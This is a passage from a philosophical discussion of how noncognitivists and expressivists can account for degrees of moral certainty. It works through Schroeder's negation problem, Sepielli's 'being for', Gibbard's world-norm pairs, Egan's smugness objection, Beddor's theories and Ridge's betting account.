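The hybrid accounts could not easily explain Clara's doubt about whether happiness is what matters, because they tied certitude to a belief about non-moral facts and she had no doubts about those. Andrew Sepielli leaves that belief out and places both certitude and importance in the desire-like attitude. He can do this because he gives the attitude two parts, a structure Mark Schroeder had introduced to solve an older problem about the word "not".

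### Too few places for a "not"

In the 1960s Peter Geach objected that noncognitivists had explained only what people do when they assert that something is wrong. People also use the word "wrong" without asserting that anything is wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example, "If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong." Someone can accept this conditional without disapproving of lying, so "lying is wrong" does not express disapproval here. Yet it must mean the same as it does on its own, because otherwise nobody could validly infer from the conditional and "lying is wrong" that getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

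This is the Frege–Geach problem. Expressivists since R. M. Hare have replied that a complex moral sentence expresses its own attitude, which depends on the attitudes its parts express when they stand alone. They must then say what this attitude is and why it conflicts with the attitudes it should conflict with. In *How expressivists can and should solve their problem with negation*, Schroeder (2008) argues that they had not done this even for "murder is wrong" and "murder is not wrong".

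The difficulty, which Schroeder credits to Nicholas Unwin, is that "Jon thinks that murder is wrong" has three places for a "not", while "Jon disapproves of murder" has only two. The last column of the table gives Schroeder's repair.

| Jon's view | In terms of disapproval | In terms of being for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jon thinks that murder is wrong | Jon disapproves of murder | Jon is for blaming for murder |
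| Jon does not think that murder is wrong | Jon does not disapprove of murder | Jon is not for blaming for murder |
| Jon thinks that murder is not wrong | ? | Jon is for not blaming for murder |
| Jon thinks that not murdering is wrong | Jon disapproves of not murdering | Jon is for blaming for not murdering |

The three negated sentences mean different things. Jon may merely lack the view that murder is wrong, think it permissible, or think it obligatory. Disapproval alone cannot account for the thought that murder is permissible.

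Many expressivists filled the gap with a second attitude, tolerance. But they then had to explain why Jon can't consistently disapprove of murder and tolerate it. Two beliefs are inconsistent when they can't both be true, and two intentions when nobody could carry out both. In each case, a person has the same kind of attitude towards two incompatible things. Disapproval and tolerance are instead different kinds of attitude towards the same thing. Schroeder complains that earlier expressivists only assumed that these two attitudes conflict.

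Disapproval of something else won't fill the gap either. Suppose "whistling is not wrong" expressed disapproval of some act X, and "not whistling is not wrong" expressed disapproval of some act Y. For the first to conflict with the judgement that whistling is wrong, X would have to be incompatible with whistling. Y would likewise have to be incompatible with not whistling. So X could happen only when Jon is not whistling and Y only when he is, which makes X and Y incompatible and disapproval of both inconsistent. But Jon can consistently think that he may whistle and that he need not.

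This problem does not arise for "grass is not green". Schroeder's explanation is that believing grass to be green combines a general attitude, belief, with a property, being green, and the "not" goes between them. It is not a special "believing-green" attitude towards grass. He divides disapproval in the same way, into a general practical attitude that he calls "being for" and a relation such as blaming. People who are for something tend to do it, other things being equal. On this account, to think murder wrong is to be for blaming for murder, and to think it not wrong is to be for not blaming for it. These two states conflict because their objects are incompatible, just as intentions to do incompatible things conflict.

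The repair also works for Geach's argument, if we read the conditional as "either lying is not wrong, or getting your little brother to lie is wrong". Someone who accepts both premises and denies the conclusion is for three things:

- blaming for lying
- either not blaming for lying, or blaming for getting a little brother to lie
- not blaming for getting a little brother to lie

Nobody could do all three, so it is inconsistent to be for them all.

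John Skorupski objected that the negation problem would return for any moral sentence that directly expressed being for an action. If "one ought to give to charity" expressed being for giving to charity, there would again be no place in the attitude for the "not" in "it is not the case that one ought to give to charity". Köhler (2012) replies in *The Frege-Geach Objection to Expressivism* that Schroeder can exclude such sentences, because on Schroeder's view every moral predicate contributes a relation, which provides a place for the "not".

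Schroeder is not an expressivist. He thinks expressivists should say all this, and that expressivism looks less plausible the more one learns about what it commits them to.

### Degrees of being for and degrees of blame

Smith also objected that structure was missing, because desires have only one kind of strength and moral judgements need two. Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, saw that Schroeder's repair supplies this structure. Certitude is how strongly someone is for blaming, and importance is the severity of the blame she is for.

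Bykvist and Olson, who reject the proposal, illustrate it with two cases. A man who is strongly for weakly blaming people for not paying their taxes is very sure that tax evasion is a minor wrong. A man who is weakly for strongly blaming people for eating factory-farmed chicken only suspects that eating it is a major wrong. Ann and Ben differ in the same way. Ann is for, to degree 0.9, mildly blaming people who eat eggs. Ben is for, to degree 0.18, severely blaming them and, to degree 0.82, not blaming them at all. If both become certain that eating eggs is wrong, Ann is fully for mild blame and Ben is fully for severe blame.

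None of this depends on what anyone believes about hens or happiness, so the proposal leaves room for fundamental moral uncertainty.

The link between wrongness and blame also has some independent support. Beddor traces it to John Stuart Mill, who thought that to call an act wrong is to say that the agent ought to be punished for it, if only by his own conscience. The link also helps noncognitivists explain how moral attitudes differ from other desires. Beddor can want a cookie without thinking it wrong to go without one, because he does not approve of blaming himself for not eating one.

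Sepielli argues that any version of noncognitivism with a chance of solving the Frege–Geach problem, and some related problems about probabilistic consistency, can also answer Smith's argument. A version that can't solve the Frege–Geach problem is implausible anyway, so on his view Smith's challenge is no additional reason to reject noncognitivism.

However, an attitude with a second place for a "not" may still lack a second scale. Not intending to go differs from intending not to go, for example, but it is a further question whether anyone can intend something to degree 0.9. The related problems about probability matter more here. If Jon is 0.9 certain that lying is wrong, he can't rationally also be 0.9 certain that it is not wrong, and a theory that explains why must already include an attitude that comes in suitable degrees. Sepielli's conclusion is quite safe if solving those problems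 is part of the condition. But then the difficulty is in meeting the condition, and the objections to his account are mostly about whether being for can meet it.

### Preferring a tautology

Sepielli also has to solve the normalisation problem by identifying a maximum degree of being for. An anonymous reviewer suggested to Bykvist and Olson that a person is for something to degree 1 when there is nothing she is more for. They reply that anyone who found utilitarianism likelier than any other moral theory would then have to be certain of it. For example, someone who gave utilitarianism a credence of 0.4 and two rival theories 0.3 each would count as certain of utilitarianism, unless the comparison included something she was bound to favour even more.

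Sepielli's own solution fixes the top of the scale by analogy with probability theory. There, the claim that some possible event or other will happen has probability 1, and nobody can rationally be more confident of any particular event than of this. Similarly, he says that everyone must be for "blaming or not blaming" to degree 1, which corresponds to being certain that an act is either wrong or not wrong. Someone who is fully certain that torture is wrong is as much for blaming for torture as she is for blaming or not blaming for it. This does not show that the values below the top must behave like probabilities, and Julia Staffel has since examined that question for this model.

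Bykvist and Olson think that this solution has an absurd consequence. Suppose Jon is 0.9 certain that breaking promises is wrong. He is then

- for blaming people who break promises, to degree 0.9
- for not blaming them, to degree 0.1
- for blaming or not blaming them, to degree 1

So Jon is more for "blaming or not blaming" than for blaming. If people prefer what they are more for, he prefers the former. This is like someone who favours happiness, though slightly less than freedom, and therefore prefers "being happy or not being happy" to being happy.

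The objection rests on a difference between confidence and preference. If Jon rates being happy at 9 and not being happy at 1, he should rate "happy or not happy" somewhere between them, because he will get one or the other. Bykvist and Olson cite a principle of preference logic under which "X or not-X" never ranks above the better of the two. But degrees of confidence in X and in not-X add up, so a person is always at least as confident of "X or not-X" as of X. One attitude can fit both rules only when someone is completely certain of X or of not-X.

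Still, Sepielli's defenders can deny that being more for one thing than another is preferring it. Suppose Jon has promised to be in Leeds on Friday and can get there only by train or by bus. He is fully committed to going by one or the other, and a little less committed to going by train. It doesn't follow that he would rather go "by train or bus" than by train, and he may hate buses. So a person can, without absurdity, be more committed to "train or bus" than to "train".

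Bykvist and Olson anticipated that Sepielli might distinguish his notion of being for from the ordinary one. They doubted that there was any relevant difference, since being for has to motivate people and so must resemble preference. But plans motivate people too, and Schroeder's repair gives expressivists a reason to choose plans over preferences. Jon can consistently want to go out tonight and also want to stay in, so an ordinary desire would not explain why he can't consistently think murder both wrong and not wrong. For this reason, Schroeder modeled the attitude on intention in his paper on negation, although in his later book *Being For* he called it "akin to desire".

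Jon could fail to make the journey to Leeds, but he will either blame promise-breakers or not blame them whatever he decides. In 2012 Bykvist and Olson doubted that anyone could be motivated to perform such a "tautologous" act. MacAskill and colleagues, including Bykvist, press this doubt less hard in their revised version. They allow Sepielli to insist that being certain that an act is either wrong or not wrong just is being in this curious motivational state, and they rest their objection mainly on the preference.

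Their concession seems right. A plan to either blame or not blame is idle, but the belief that it will either rain or not rain is also fairly idle, and nobody minds using that belief to mark the top of the credence scale. The preference objection succeeds if being for something is a kind of preference, but a defender can answer it by treating being for as a kind of plan.

### Whether plans come in degrees

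That answer makes another objection more pressing. Bykvist and Olson object that Sepielli never argues that the attitude of being for comes in degrees, and their main example of an attitude that may not come in degrees is planning. One plan can be more likely than another to survive new information, but that is a difference in robustness rather than in the degree of the attitude.

Goldstein, in *A preface paradox for intention*, argues that intentions come in degrees. In the usual preface paradox, an author believes each statement in her book but also believes that the book contains a mistake. Goldstein argues that a similar paradox arises for intentions, and that someone who intends to do each of several things therefore need not intend to do them all. Someone might intend to run each of twenty errands on Saturday without intending to run all twenty, because she expects to drop one. This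 makes sense if she has a high but not complete degree of intention for each errand.

Beddor uses Goldstein's theory to defend a version of Sepielli's account, on which a person's certitude that an act is wrong is the degree to which they plan to blame people for it. Goldstein's theory builds on Michael Bratman's view that planning to do something consists in being disposed to do it, to look for the means of doing it, and to avoid reconsidering whether to do it. Dispositions come in degrees. How fragile a statue is, for example, depends on the proportion of relevant cases, such as drops from various heights, in which it would break. Similarly, Ava plans to degree 0.8 to blame meat-eaters if she would manifest the dispositions that make up the plan in 80 per cent of some relevant class of cases.

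On this theory, the scale runs from 0 to 1. The minimum is 0 because nobody can manifest a disposition in fewer than zero cases. The maximum is 1 because everyone satisfies "blaming or not blaming" in every case, has no need to look for the means to it, and would gain nothing by reconsidering it. Goldstein also argues that a rational person's degree of planning to do one or the other of two incompatible things is the sum of her degrees of planning to do each.

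The objection from gradability therefore has a reasonable answer, but it raises a problem that Beddor does not discuss. Being disposed not to reconsider a plan looks much like robustness. If readiness to reconsider lowers someone's degree of planning, it also lowers his certitude, and the account can no longer allow for the moral weathervane. A defender could drop this disposition and keep the other two, but it is one of the main ways in which Beddor thinks plans resemble beliefs.

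### Moods and rewards

The attitude of being for is supposed to move people to act, so listlessness can weaken it. Bykvist and Olson point out that this leaves Sepielli's account worse off than Lenman's and Ridge's, which they had found immune to general losses of motivation.

A defender might reply that only proportions matter. Suppose Jon's inclination to blame promise-breakers has strength 9 and his inclination not to blame them has strength 1. His certitude is 0.9, the first inclination's share of the total, and it stays at 0.9 if listlessness halves both strengths. Falling in love, which did affect certitude on Ridge's 2007 account, would not affect it here, because romantic desires are not part of the comparison. But moods need not weaken both inclinations equally. Blaming people takes more energy than leaving them alone, so listlessness might reduce the first inclination from 9 to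 3 and leave the second at 1. Jon's certitude would then fall to 0.75 merely because he was tired of everything. The dispositional theory has the same difficulty, since a listless Jon would probably blame promise-breakers in fewer of the relevant cases.

Rewards for having an attitude, such as the demon's offer to spare your family, raise a similar problem. Bykvist and Olson add an example without a demon, in which a utilitarian is certain that murder is wrong but is not for blaming murderers, because he thinks that blame makes the world less happy. Sepielli could replace blame with avoiding, an alternative Schroeder mentions, since the utilitarian is presumably for avoiding murder. But to represent importance, Sepielli needs a relation that comes in degrees, as blame does, and a demon could just as easily reward people for planning to avoid things.

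Beddor illustrates the objection with a speaker who fully plans to blame meat-eaters but is not sure that eating meat is wrong. On his account, this combination should be incoherent. He replies that it does sound odd. He also argues that if wrong acts are those that warrant blame, any reason to doubt that eating meat is wrong is also a reason not to blame people for it, and so a reason not to plan to. This argument shows at most that the speaker has a reason to give up her plan. She may have a stronger reason to keep it, for instance if her job depends on it, and she may keep it while her doubts remain. Beddor needs to show that she cannot have the plan and the doubts together, because his account identifies her certitude with her degree of planning.

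Sepielli finally observes that other expressivists have the same trouble, since "I fully disapprove of eating meat, but I'm not sure that it's wrong" sounds at least as coherent. He is right, so the objection gives expressivists no reason to prefer a rival expressivist account to his. But his observation doesn't help expressivists against cognitivists. Of the objections to his account, this one seems the hardest to answer.

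### Treating belief as being for

Even if degrees of being for run from 0 to 1, Sepielli still has to explain how people compare their moral certitude with their certitude about facts. Ridge, who calls both Sepielli's theory and his own abandoned one "motivational", says such comparisons seem to require a "common coin".

Schroeder argues that expressivists need one attitude for all sentences, and should therefore analyse belief itself as a kind of being for. Believing that grass is green would then mean being for proceeding as if grass is green. His argument starts from sentences that mix fact and morality, such as "murder is wrong and grass is green", which is inconsistent with both "murder is not wrong" and "grass is not green". If the mixed sentence expresses being for, his account of that attitude explains the first inconsistency but not the second. If it expresses a belief, the second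 is easy to explain but the first is not. A third attitude would explain neither.

On this view, someone who is surer of arithmetic than of utilitarianism is more strongly for proceeding as if 2 + 2 = 4 than for blaming people who fail to maximise happiness. Both levels of confidence are degrees of the same attitude, so the objection no longer applies.

Bykvist and Olson reply that the other objections now apply to every belief. If a demon threatened Jon's family unless he was for proceeding as if a rotten bridge was safe, he would count as confident that it was safe. If he became listless, he might count as less sure that 2 + 2 = 4. Expressivists would also lose one of their main reasons for expressivism, that belief and desire are very different states and moral judgements belong with desires. Schroeder himself calls the result surprising for this reason. Bykvist and Olson add that, as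 Schroeder argued in *Being For*, the resulting theory fails to assign meanings to sentences about what is possible or about past and future. MacAskill and colleagues expect many expressivists to be reluctant to accept these consequences.

Beddor instead offers a way to get a common scale by reducing plans to beliefs. Some philosophers hold that planning to do something is believing that one will do it, where the belief itself disposes one to try. A student who believes an oracle's prediction that she will fail an exam does not plan to fail, because her belief does not dispose her to try. On this view, Ava's certitude of 0.8 that eating meat is wrong is a credence of 0.8 that she will blame people who eat it, provided this credence guides her practical reasoning. The account then needs no separate theory of how being for comes in degrees, what its maximum is, or how to compare it with belief.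 Beddor thinks the account is still expressivist, because Ava's belief is about her own future reactions and has no moral content.

But people can be surer that something was wrong than that they will blame anyone for it. Suppose a father learns that his daughter has stolen money from a friend. He is certain that this was wrong, but he knows himself well enough to be nearly certain that he will not blame her, and he does not want to resist his leniency. Beddor's account implies that he plans, to a high degree, not to blame her, and is therefore nearly certain that she did nothing wrong.

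## Confidence spread over facts and norms together

Sepielli's account starts from a single attitude, and much of the trouble with it concerns how strongly a person can hold that attitude. Allan Gibbard instead models all of a person's factual and moral views together. His model gives noncognitivists a tidy way to represent moral confidence, but they still have to explain what moral confidence consists in.

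### Pairs of worlds and norms

Philosophers often represent a factual belief by the set of possible worlds (complete ways things might be) in which it is true. The belief that lobsters feel pain corresponds to all the worlds in which they do. If noncognitivists are right, a set of worlds can't represent a moral judgement, because two people can agree completely about which world they live in and still disagree about what is wrong in it.

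Gibbard therefore adds a second element. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) he pairs each world with a complete system of norms, which classifies every act in every possible situation as forbidden, required or optional. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003) he replaces the norms with a complete plan for what to do in any situation. According to Gibbard (2009), in *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, the state of mind that a normative assertion expresses is "accepting a system of norms" in the earlier book and something like having a plan in the later one. Nobody has a complete plan or a complete picture of the world, so people rule out some of the pairs and leave the rest open.

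The content of a judgement is the set of pairs at which it holds:

- "Lobsters feel pain" holds at every pair whose world contains lobsters that feel pain, whatever the norm.
- "It is wrong to boil an animal that feels pain" holds at every pair whose norm forbids this, whatever the world.
- "It is wrong to boil lobsters" holds at every pair whose norm forbids boiling lobsters as they are in that world.

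Ordinary logic then applies to moral sentences. The negation of a judgement holds at every pair where the judgement doesn't, and a conjunction holds at the pairs where both its parts do. An argument is valid if its conclusion holds at every pair where all its premises hold, so the third judgement above follows from the first two. Mixed sentences such as "murder is wrong and grass is green" need no special treatment, and nobody has to follow Schroeder's recommendation to reinterpret factual belief as a kind of "being for".

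### Putting weights on the pairs

We can represent degrees of confidence by spreading a probability measure over the pairs, as Bayesians do over possible worlds. Suppose Nora is 0.7 confident that lobsters feel pain. She also puts a weight of 0.6 on a norm that forbids boiling an animal that feels pain, and 0.4 on a norm that permits it. Her two doubts are independent, so we can multiply the numbers.

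| | Norm forbids boiling an animal that feels pain (0.6) | Norm permits it (0.4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lobsters feel pain (0.7) | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Lobsters feel no pain (0.3) | 0.18 | 0.12 |

If both norms permit boiling an animal that feels nothing, boiling lobsters is wrong only in the top left cell, so Nora's credence that it is wrong is 0.42.

Now suppose she learns that lobsters do feel pain. The bottom row falls to 0 and the top row is scaled up to total 1, so her credence rises to 0.42 ÷ 0.7 = 0.6. No further fact about lobsters will remove the remaining doubt, which is fundamental moral uncertainty. If she had instead settled on the stricter norm and learned nothing about lobsters, her credence would have risen to 0.42 ÷ 0.6 = 0.7, and her remaining doubt would have been empirical.

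The model passes most of the tests that other accounts failed. Being fully certain that an act is wrong means putting all one's weight on fact-norm pairs in which it is wrong, so the model doesn't need to define a maximal desire. Nora can be surer that lobsters feel pain than that boiling them is wrong, because one measure of confidence covers both. Norms can also grade wrongs by size, separately from the weight a person puts on them. Ann puts 0.9 of her weight on norms that treat eating eggs as a wrong of size 2, and Ben puts 0.18 of his on norms that treat it as a wrong of size 10. Clara can be certain that a vegetarian diet maximises happiness and still divide her weight between norms that require maximising happiness and norms that don't.

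But a cognitivist could use the same table, with the same numbers, by treating the columns as two hypotheses about the moral facts. So a noncognitivist can't use the table to explain what it is about Nora that makes the weight on the stricter norm 0.6 rather than 0.2. Acceptance alone doesn't explain it either, because Nora and a friend whose weight on the norm is 0.2 would both count as undecided, having neither accepted nor rejected it.

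Even being undecided is hard to explain. To think that boiling lobsters is permissible, Nora has to rule out every pair whose norm forbids it. If ruling out a norm just meant not accepting it, she would already have ruled out both norms, since she accepts neither. The noncognitivist needs an attitude of rejection that conflicts with acceptance, which is the negation problem again. In *Some problems for Gibbard's norm-expressivism*, Sinnott-Armstrong (1993) argued that where Gibbard solves his theory's problems, the solutions "in effect give up expressivism". This objection would also be fair against the weights if the only way to explain them were to say that Nora half believes the norm is correct.

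The weights could be several things. If they were the strengths of Nora's desires to comply with each norm, a bout of listlessness could change them unevenly, as it could on Sepielli's view. Ridge proposes to fix them by how she would bet. Yalcin's *Bayesian Expressivism* compares Gibbard's plans with the idea that "ought" expresses expected utility, the value of an act's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. But expected utility alone would not separate certitude from importance, since Ann and Ben both arrive at 1.8, and that shared number was the original problem.

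The weights also have to support reasoning in the other direction, from morality to facts. Suppose that Nora's sister, whom she trusts completely, tells her that boiling lobsters isn't wrong but doesn't say why. Nora should drop the top left cell. The other three cells add up to 0.58, and the one where lobsters feel pain has 0.28, so her credence that they feel pain should fall from 0.7 to about 0.48. This is sensible for a cognitivist, because the sister may know something about lobsters. But if the weight on the norm is the strength of an attitude against boiling, it is harder to see why a change in that attitude should affect what Nora thinks lobsters feel. It would be wishful thinking to conclude that boiling probably doesn't hurt lobsters because one has stopped minding it.

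### Admitting that one might be mistaken

Quasi-realists first considered moral doubt as expressed in sentences that sensible people often say, such as "I believe lying is wrong, but I might be mistaken." If believing that lying is wrong is disapproving of it, an expressivist has to explain what the speaker thinks she might be mistaken about.

Blackburn's answer, in a 1998 passage that Beddor quotes, starts with qualities he admires, including information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. He knows that other people form bad opinions because they fall short in these respects, and he can't exempt himself. So a speaker who admits that she might be wrong about lying acknowledges that her disapproval might be due to such a defect, and that she might stop disapproving if she improved. Lenman built his account of certitude on the same idea.

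In *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, Andy Egan (2007) accepts that instability under improvement accounts surprisingly well for ordinary moral mistakes and can explain many of our worries about being wrong. His objection concerns convictions so basic that no improvement would dislodge them.

Suppose Ava is convinced that hurting animals for fun is wrong, and she would keep this conviction however informed, sensitive and imaginative she became. On Blackburn's analysis, to think that she might be mistaken is to think that she might give the conviction up after improving. She wouldn't, so she can't be mistaken. Hal thinks that animals exist for our amusement, and his view would survive everything he would count as an improvement. Ava can still think Hal mistaken, since she disapproves of what he approves of. She therefore has a guarantee against basic moral error that Hal lacks, and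 she has it only because she is the one making the assessment. In Egan's words, quasi-realism implies that "I can't be fundamentally wrong about morality, though others can". Many people find this smug, and it conflicts with the quasi-realist's aim of vindicating ordinary moral thought, which contains no such guarantee.

Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan was wrong to distinguish between a belief's surviving improvement and its being true. If a belief is false, "an improvement is clearly on the cards, namely, replacing it with the truth". Any conviction that survives every improvement is therefore true, whether it is Ava's or Hal's, so the asymmetry disappears. If Hal is wrong about animals, there is an improvement he has yet to make, whether or not he would recognise it as one.

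Beddor objects that the analysis has also become circular. Blackburn set out to explain moral error as a failure to survive improvement, but he now explains improvement partly as the removal of moral error. Even if expressivists needn't offer a non-circular definition of error, they owe an account of Ava's state of mind when she admits that she might be wrong, and a circular analysis leaves that state unexplained.

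The reply also turns a reasonable thought into a contradiction. Ava may suspect that a person could know every non-moral fact, be perfectly sensitive and imaginative, and still get some moral question wrong. So she says, "Even if my belief that eating meat is wrong would survive all that, it might be mistaken." On Blackburn's analysis, this means that even if the belief survived improvement, it might not survive improvement.

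Beddor takes another objection, about grammar, from Schroeder. Expressivists deny that "eating meat is not wrong" means "I wouldn't disapprove of eating meat if I were improved", because the first sentence expresses an attitude and the second reports a fact about the speaker. But on Blackburn's analysis, "eating meat might not be wrong" means "I might not disapprove of eating meat if I were improved". It would be odd if adding "might" to two sentences with different meanings made them mean the same thing.

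Some expressivists have defended the improvement idea or tried to make its consequences easier to accept. Lenman, in *Gibbardian Humility* (2014), suggests asking what sort of vice smugness is, in the hope that Egan's charge will then look less worrying. Valencia Pacheco, in *Expressivism and Moral Epistemology* (2023), uses improvement to explain moral evidence. Rational people proportion their confidence to their evidence, and on this view evidence for a moral judgement indicates that the judgement would survive improvement. Learning that shrimps have no central nervous system, for example, should make someone more confident that she may eat them, because it makes that judgement more likely to survive. This explains well why evidence should affect moral confidence, but Ava's case remains a difficulty, since she can be sure that a judgement would survive improvement and still doubt it. Valencia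 Pacheco doesn't offer the account as a complete solution to Smith's problem.

### Fallibility as uncertainty

Beddor proposes to explain the admission without mentioning improvement. He starts from a view about the word "might" called credal expressivism. On this view, someone who says "it might be raining" expresses some credence, however small, that it is raining, rather than describing her evidence. One argument for the view concerns a dog, Fido, who believes that his owner might give him a bone. It is far-fetched to suppose that Fido has beliefs about what his information leaves open. More plausibly, he just has some credence that he will get a bone.

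On this view, a speaker who says "I believe lying is wrong, but I might be mistaken" reports a belief and then expresses some credence that lying isn't wrong. The two are compatible because belief doesn't require certainty. The same explanation applies to "I believe it's raining, but I might be mistaken", so admitting that a moral belief might be mistaken doesn't require a separate theory.

Gibbard's pairs make it easy to see that Ava's puzzling thought also becomes coherent. Whether her belief would survive improvement is a fact about her psychology, so it is part of the world in each pair, not the norm. Suppose she is 0.8 confident that it would survive, with 0.72 on pairs whose norm forbids eating meat and 0.08 on pairs whose norm permits it. If she learned that her belief would survive, she would still have a credence of 0.08 ÷ 0.8 = 0.1 that eating meat isn't wrong.

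Beddor also considers whether Egan's problem returns for certainty. Ava can say that she might be wrong about eating meat even if she became rationally certain of her view, because she gives some credence to the possibility that she would still be wrong in that case. But it would sound odd for her to say that she is already rationally certain of her view but might be mistaken, which is what we should expect if "might" expresses a credence she doesn't have.

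Some asymmetry remains. A person who is completely certain that cruelty is wrong thinks that those who deny it are mistaken, but she can't allow that she might be. But this is true of certainty about anything, including arithmetic, and of cognitivists too. Ruokonen concludes that everyone is smug about their most fundamental moral beliefs, but he defines fundamental beliefs as the completely certain ones, whereas Egan meant the ones that would survive improvement. A belief can be stable without being certain. Nothing could persuade the moral dogmatist to change his opinion about euthanasia, yet he has plenty of doubt about it. Beddor's analysis lets him admit that doubt, unlike Blackburn's original analysis.

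All this assumes that expressivists can make sense of moral credence. Ruokonen is right that the answer to Egan depends on an answer to Smith. Beddor answers Smith with the planning version of Sepielli's account. In the lobster example, Nora's weight of 0.6 on the stricter norm would be a plan, held to degree 0.6, to blame people who boil animals that feel pain.

Beddor prefers plans to desires or feelings here because plans behave more like beliefs. Plans, like beliefs, have to be consistent with one another, and the reasons for them compete in the same way. A reason to spend the afternoon at the library can outweigh a reason to stay at home, which settles the matter. Feelings don't seem to work this way. When a loved one dies after long suffering, the reasons for relief don't appear to outweigh the reasons for distress. Plans do resemble beliefs, but the father who is certain that his daughter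 did wrong and nearly certain that he won't blame her is still a problem. Beddor points out that expressivists who prefer another theory of moral credence can keep his analysis of "might" and drop the plans.

Beddor's account of Ava's doubt about improved selves is more speculative. People make conditional plans, for instance to buy groceries if the shop is open. Beddor suggests that indecision can be conditional too, and that Ava is less than fully committed to blaming meat-eaters even on the supposition that her belief would survive improvement. He admits that this indecision is strange, because Ava herself thinks no information could end it. But he thinks it is familiar from other choices. Someone choosing between becoming a surgeon and a philosopher may know everything about both careers and still feel torn.

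The comparison helps to show that such a state is possible, but it is less clear that someone in moral doubt is in that state. A person torn between two careers may think that either would be fine, and she can end her indecision by picking one. Ava can't find out whether eating meat is wrong by picking an answer. If she picked one just to be done with the question, she would presumably still wonder whether it was correct.

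### Noncognitivism without expressivism

Beddor (2022) has since suggested, in *Noncognitivism Without Expressivism*, that noncognitivists could avoid much of this trouble with moral language by giving up expressivism. On this view, moral beliefs are still desire-like states, but moral sentences are ordinary descriptions of the world.

He borrows a standard theory of the sentences from the linguist Angelika Kratzer. "People ought to give to charity" is true if people give to charity in all the best of the relevant possible worlds. The context determines how the worlds are ranked. In "hospital visitors ought to leave by 8pm", the ranking comes from the hospital's regulations. In a moral conversation, it might come from desires the speakers share. Either way, the sentence describes how things are, so its logic is the usual logic of possible worlds, and the Frege–Geach problem doesn't arise.

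The account is noncognitivist because of how it treats reports of what people believe. Beddor proposes that "Ana believes that people ought to give to charity" switches the ranking to one based on Ana's own basic desires. The report is true if, in every world that fits her factual beliefs, giving to charity best satisfies those desires.

On Beddor's theory, a person's moral beliefs depend on her actual desires rather than on her beliefs about them. Suppose Ana cares only about promoting wellbeing, but her psychoanalyst has persuaded her that she cares only about possessions. On her way home she sees a drowning child, whom she could save, though doing so would ruin her clothes. If her moral beliefs depended on her beliefs about her desires, she would believe that she ought to let the child drown. On Beddor's theory, she believes that she ought to save the child. A noncognitivist should say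 the same, since she is moved to save the child.

The theory allows for some moral indecision. Dev doesn't know whether charity relieves suffering. He wants people to give if it does and is indifferent if it doesn't. Giving is therefore best by his desires in some of the worlds he takes seriously and optional in others, so he believes neither that people ought to give nor that they needn't.

In *Noncognitivism, 'ought', and uncertainty*, Wolfgang Schwarz argues that this isn't enough. If you know what you believe and what you want, you can work out whether an act is best by your desires in all the worlds you take seriously. On Beddor's theory, there is then nothing left for you to be unsure about. Only people who are unsure of their own present beliefs and desires could be in moral doubt, which seems wrong.

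As stated, the objection goes slightly too far, because Dev may fully know his own mind and still be undecided about charity. But his indecision comes entirely from not knowing what charity achieves, and it will end when he finds out. The theory still excludes fundamental moral uncertainty. Being unsure of one's desires doesn't amount to such uncertainty either, since Ana, after her session with the psychoanalyst, is confused about what her moral views are but not in doubt about the child.

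In the lobster example, Beddor's later theory replaces the two columns with one, because Nora's actual desires supply the only ranking. If those desires are against boiling animals that feel pain, the natural extension to degrees of belief gives her a credence of 0.7 that boiling lobsters is wrong, rising to 1 when she learns that they feel pain. If they aren't, her credence is 0 throughout. So her credence can't start at 0.42, and it can't move to 0.6 when she learns that lobsters feel pain.

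The theory attributes a settled opinion even to a person with conflicting desires. Suppose that Ava wants to heal people and also wants to understand the world, and that no career would let her do both. On the usual way of ranking worlds by a list of desires, neither the surgeon's world nor the philosopher's ranks above the other, so both count as best. By her ranking, it is then false that she ought to become a surgeon and false that she ought to become a philosopher. The theory therefore classes her as believing that neither career is required and that both are permissible. Beddor had used the same example in 2020, before this theory, to illustrate a doubt that no information could settle.

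Beddor anticipates part of this problem in a footnote. He imagines Edmond, whose only basic desire is revenge and who is certain that he can get it only by publicly humiliating his enemies. The theory implies that Edmond can't coherently wonder whether he ought to humiliate them, though it seems that he might. Beddor replies that not every desire is a moral attitude. Perhaps Edmond's desire counts as one only if he would feel remorse at failing to act on it, or would still have it behind a veil of ignorance, not knowing whose enemy he was. If his desire passes such a test, it is more plausible that he is committed to thinking he ought to humiliate them. This is a reasonable reply about what Edmond believes, but it doesn't explain how he could be 0.6 sure that he ought to do it, since people can feel remorse and hold impartial ideals while doubting whether those ideals are right.

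Schwarz considers replacing the believer's desires with something less accessible to her, such as the preferences that everyone in the conversation shares. This makes matters worse, because Nora would then believe that boiling lobsters is wrong whenever the group's actual preferences were against it given her factual beliefs, even if she had no idea what those preferences were.

An expressivist could restore Nora's second column by returning to Gibbard's approach. Beddor discusses a version of expressivism on which the content of a moral sentence is a set of pairs, each consisting of a world and a ranking, and he regards something like it as the most promising form of the view. He sees no linguistic reason to adopt it, because the "ought" of hospital regulations doesn't need it and he would like one theory to cover both that "ought" and the moral one. Moral uncertainty may provide a psychological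 reason, since Nora can't be unsure between rankings unless there is more than one.

Schwarz would also bring the second column back, but he would start by treating moral judgements as genuine beliefs. People would have credences over combinations of factual and moral propositions, as Nora does in the table. The philosopher would then explain how this picture could describe people well in a world without moral facts. Schwarz calls this a hunch and asks whether anyone has tried it. To carry it out, a noncognitivist would have to find something in Nora's psychology, other than a belief about moral facts, that makes it correct to write 0.6 at the top of the first column.

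## Moral confidence as willingness to bet

Ridge suggests that 0.6 is the correct entry in Nora's table because of how much she would risk on the claim that it is wrong to boil an animal that feels pain. He thinks that earlier replies to Smith accepted too much of the challenge. Smith asked which structural feature of a desire could correspond to certitude, and noncognitivists responded by looking for extra structure in moral judgements. But certitude isn't obviously a structural feature of beliefs either. We find out how sure someone is that it will rain from whether she takes an umbrella, cancels the picnic or accepts a bet at two to one. These choices depend on many of her beliefs and desires, and most of them are hypothetical.

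Smith himself remarked that people reveal their confidence by how much they would bet when forced to choose. Ridge sees no reason why quasi-realists can't accept this and apply it to morality. If being 0.6 sure of rain is a pattern in what a person would risk on rain, being 0.6 sure that lying is wrong can be the same pattern in what she would risk on lying being wrong. Moral and factual certitude would then share a scale, so people could easily compare them.

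He concludes that if quasi-realists can solve their other problems, including the Frege–Geach problem, they can explain moral certitude as well as realists can. Realists, in this debate, are cognitivists who think that there are moral facts and that some moral beliefs represent them correctly.

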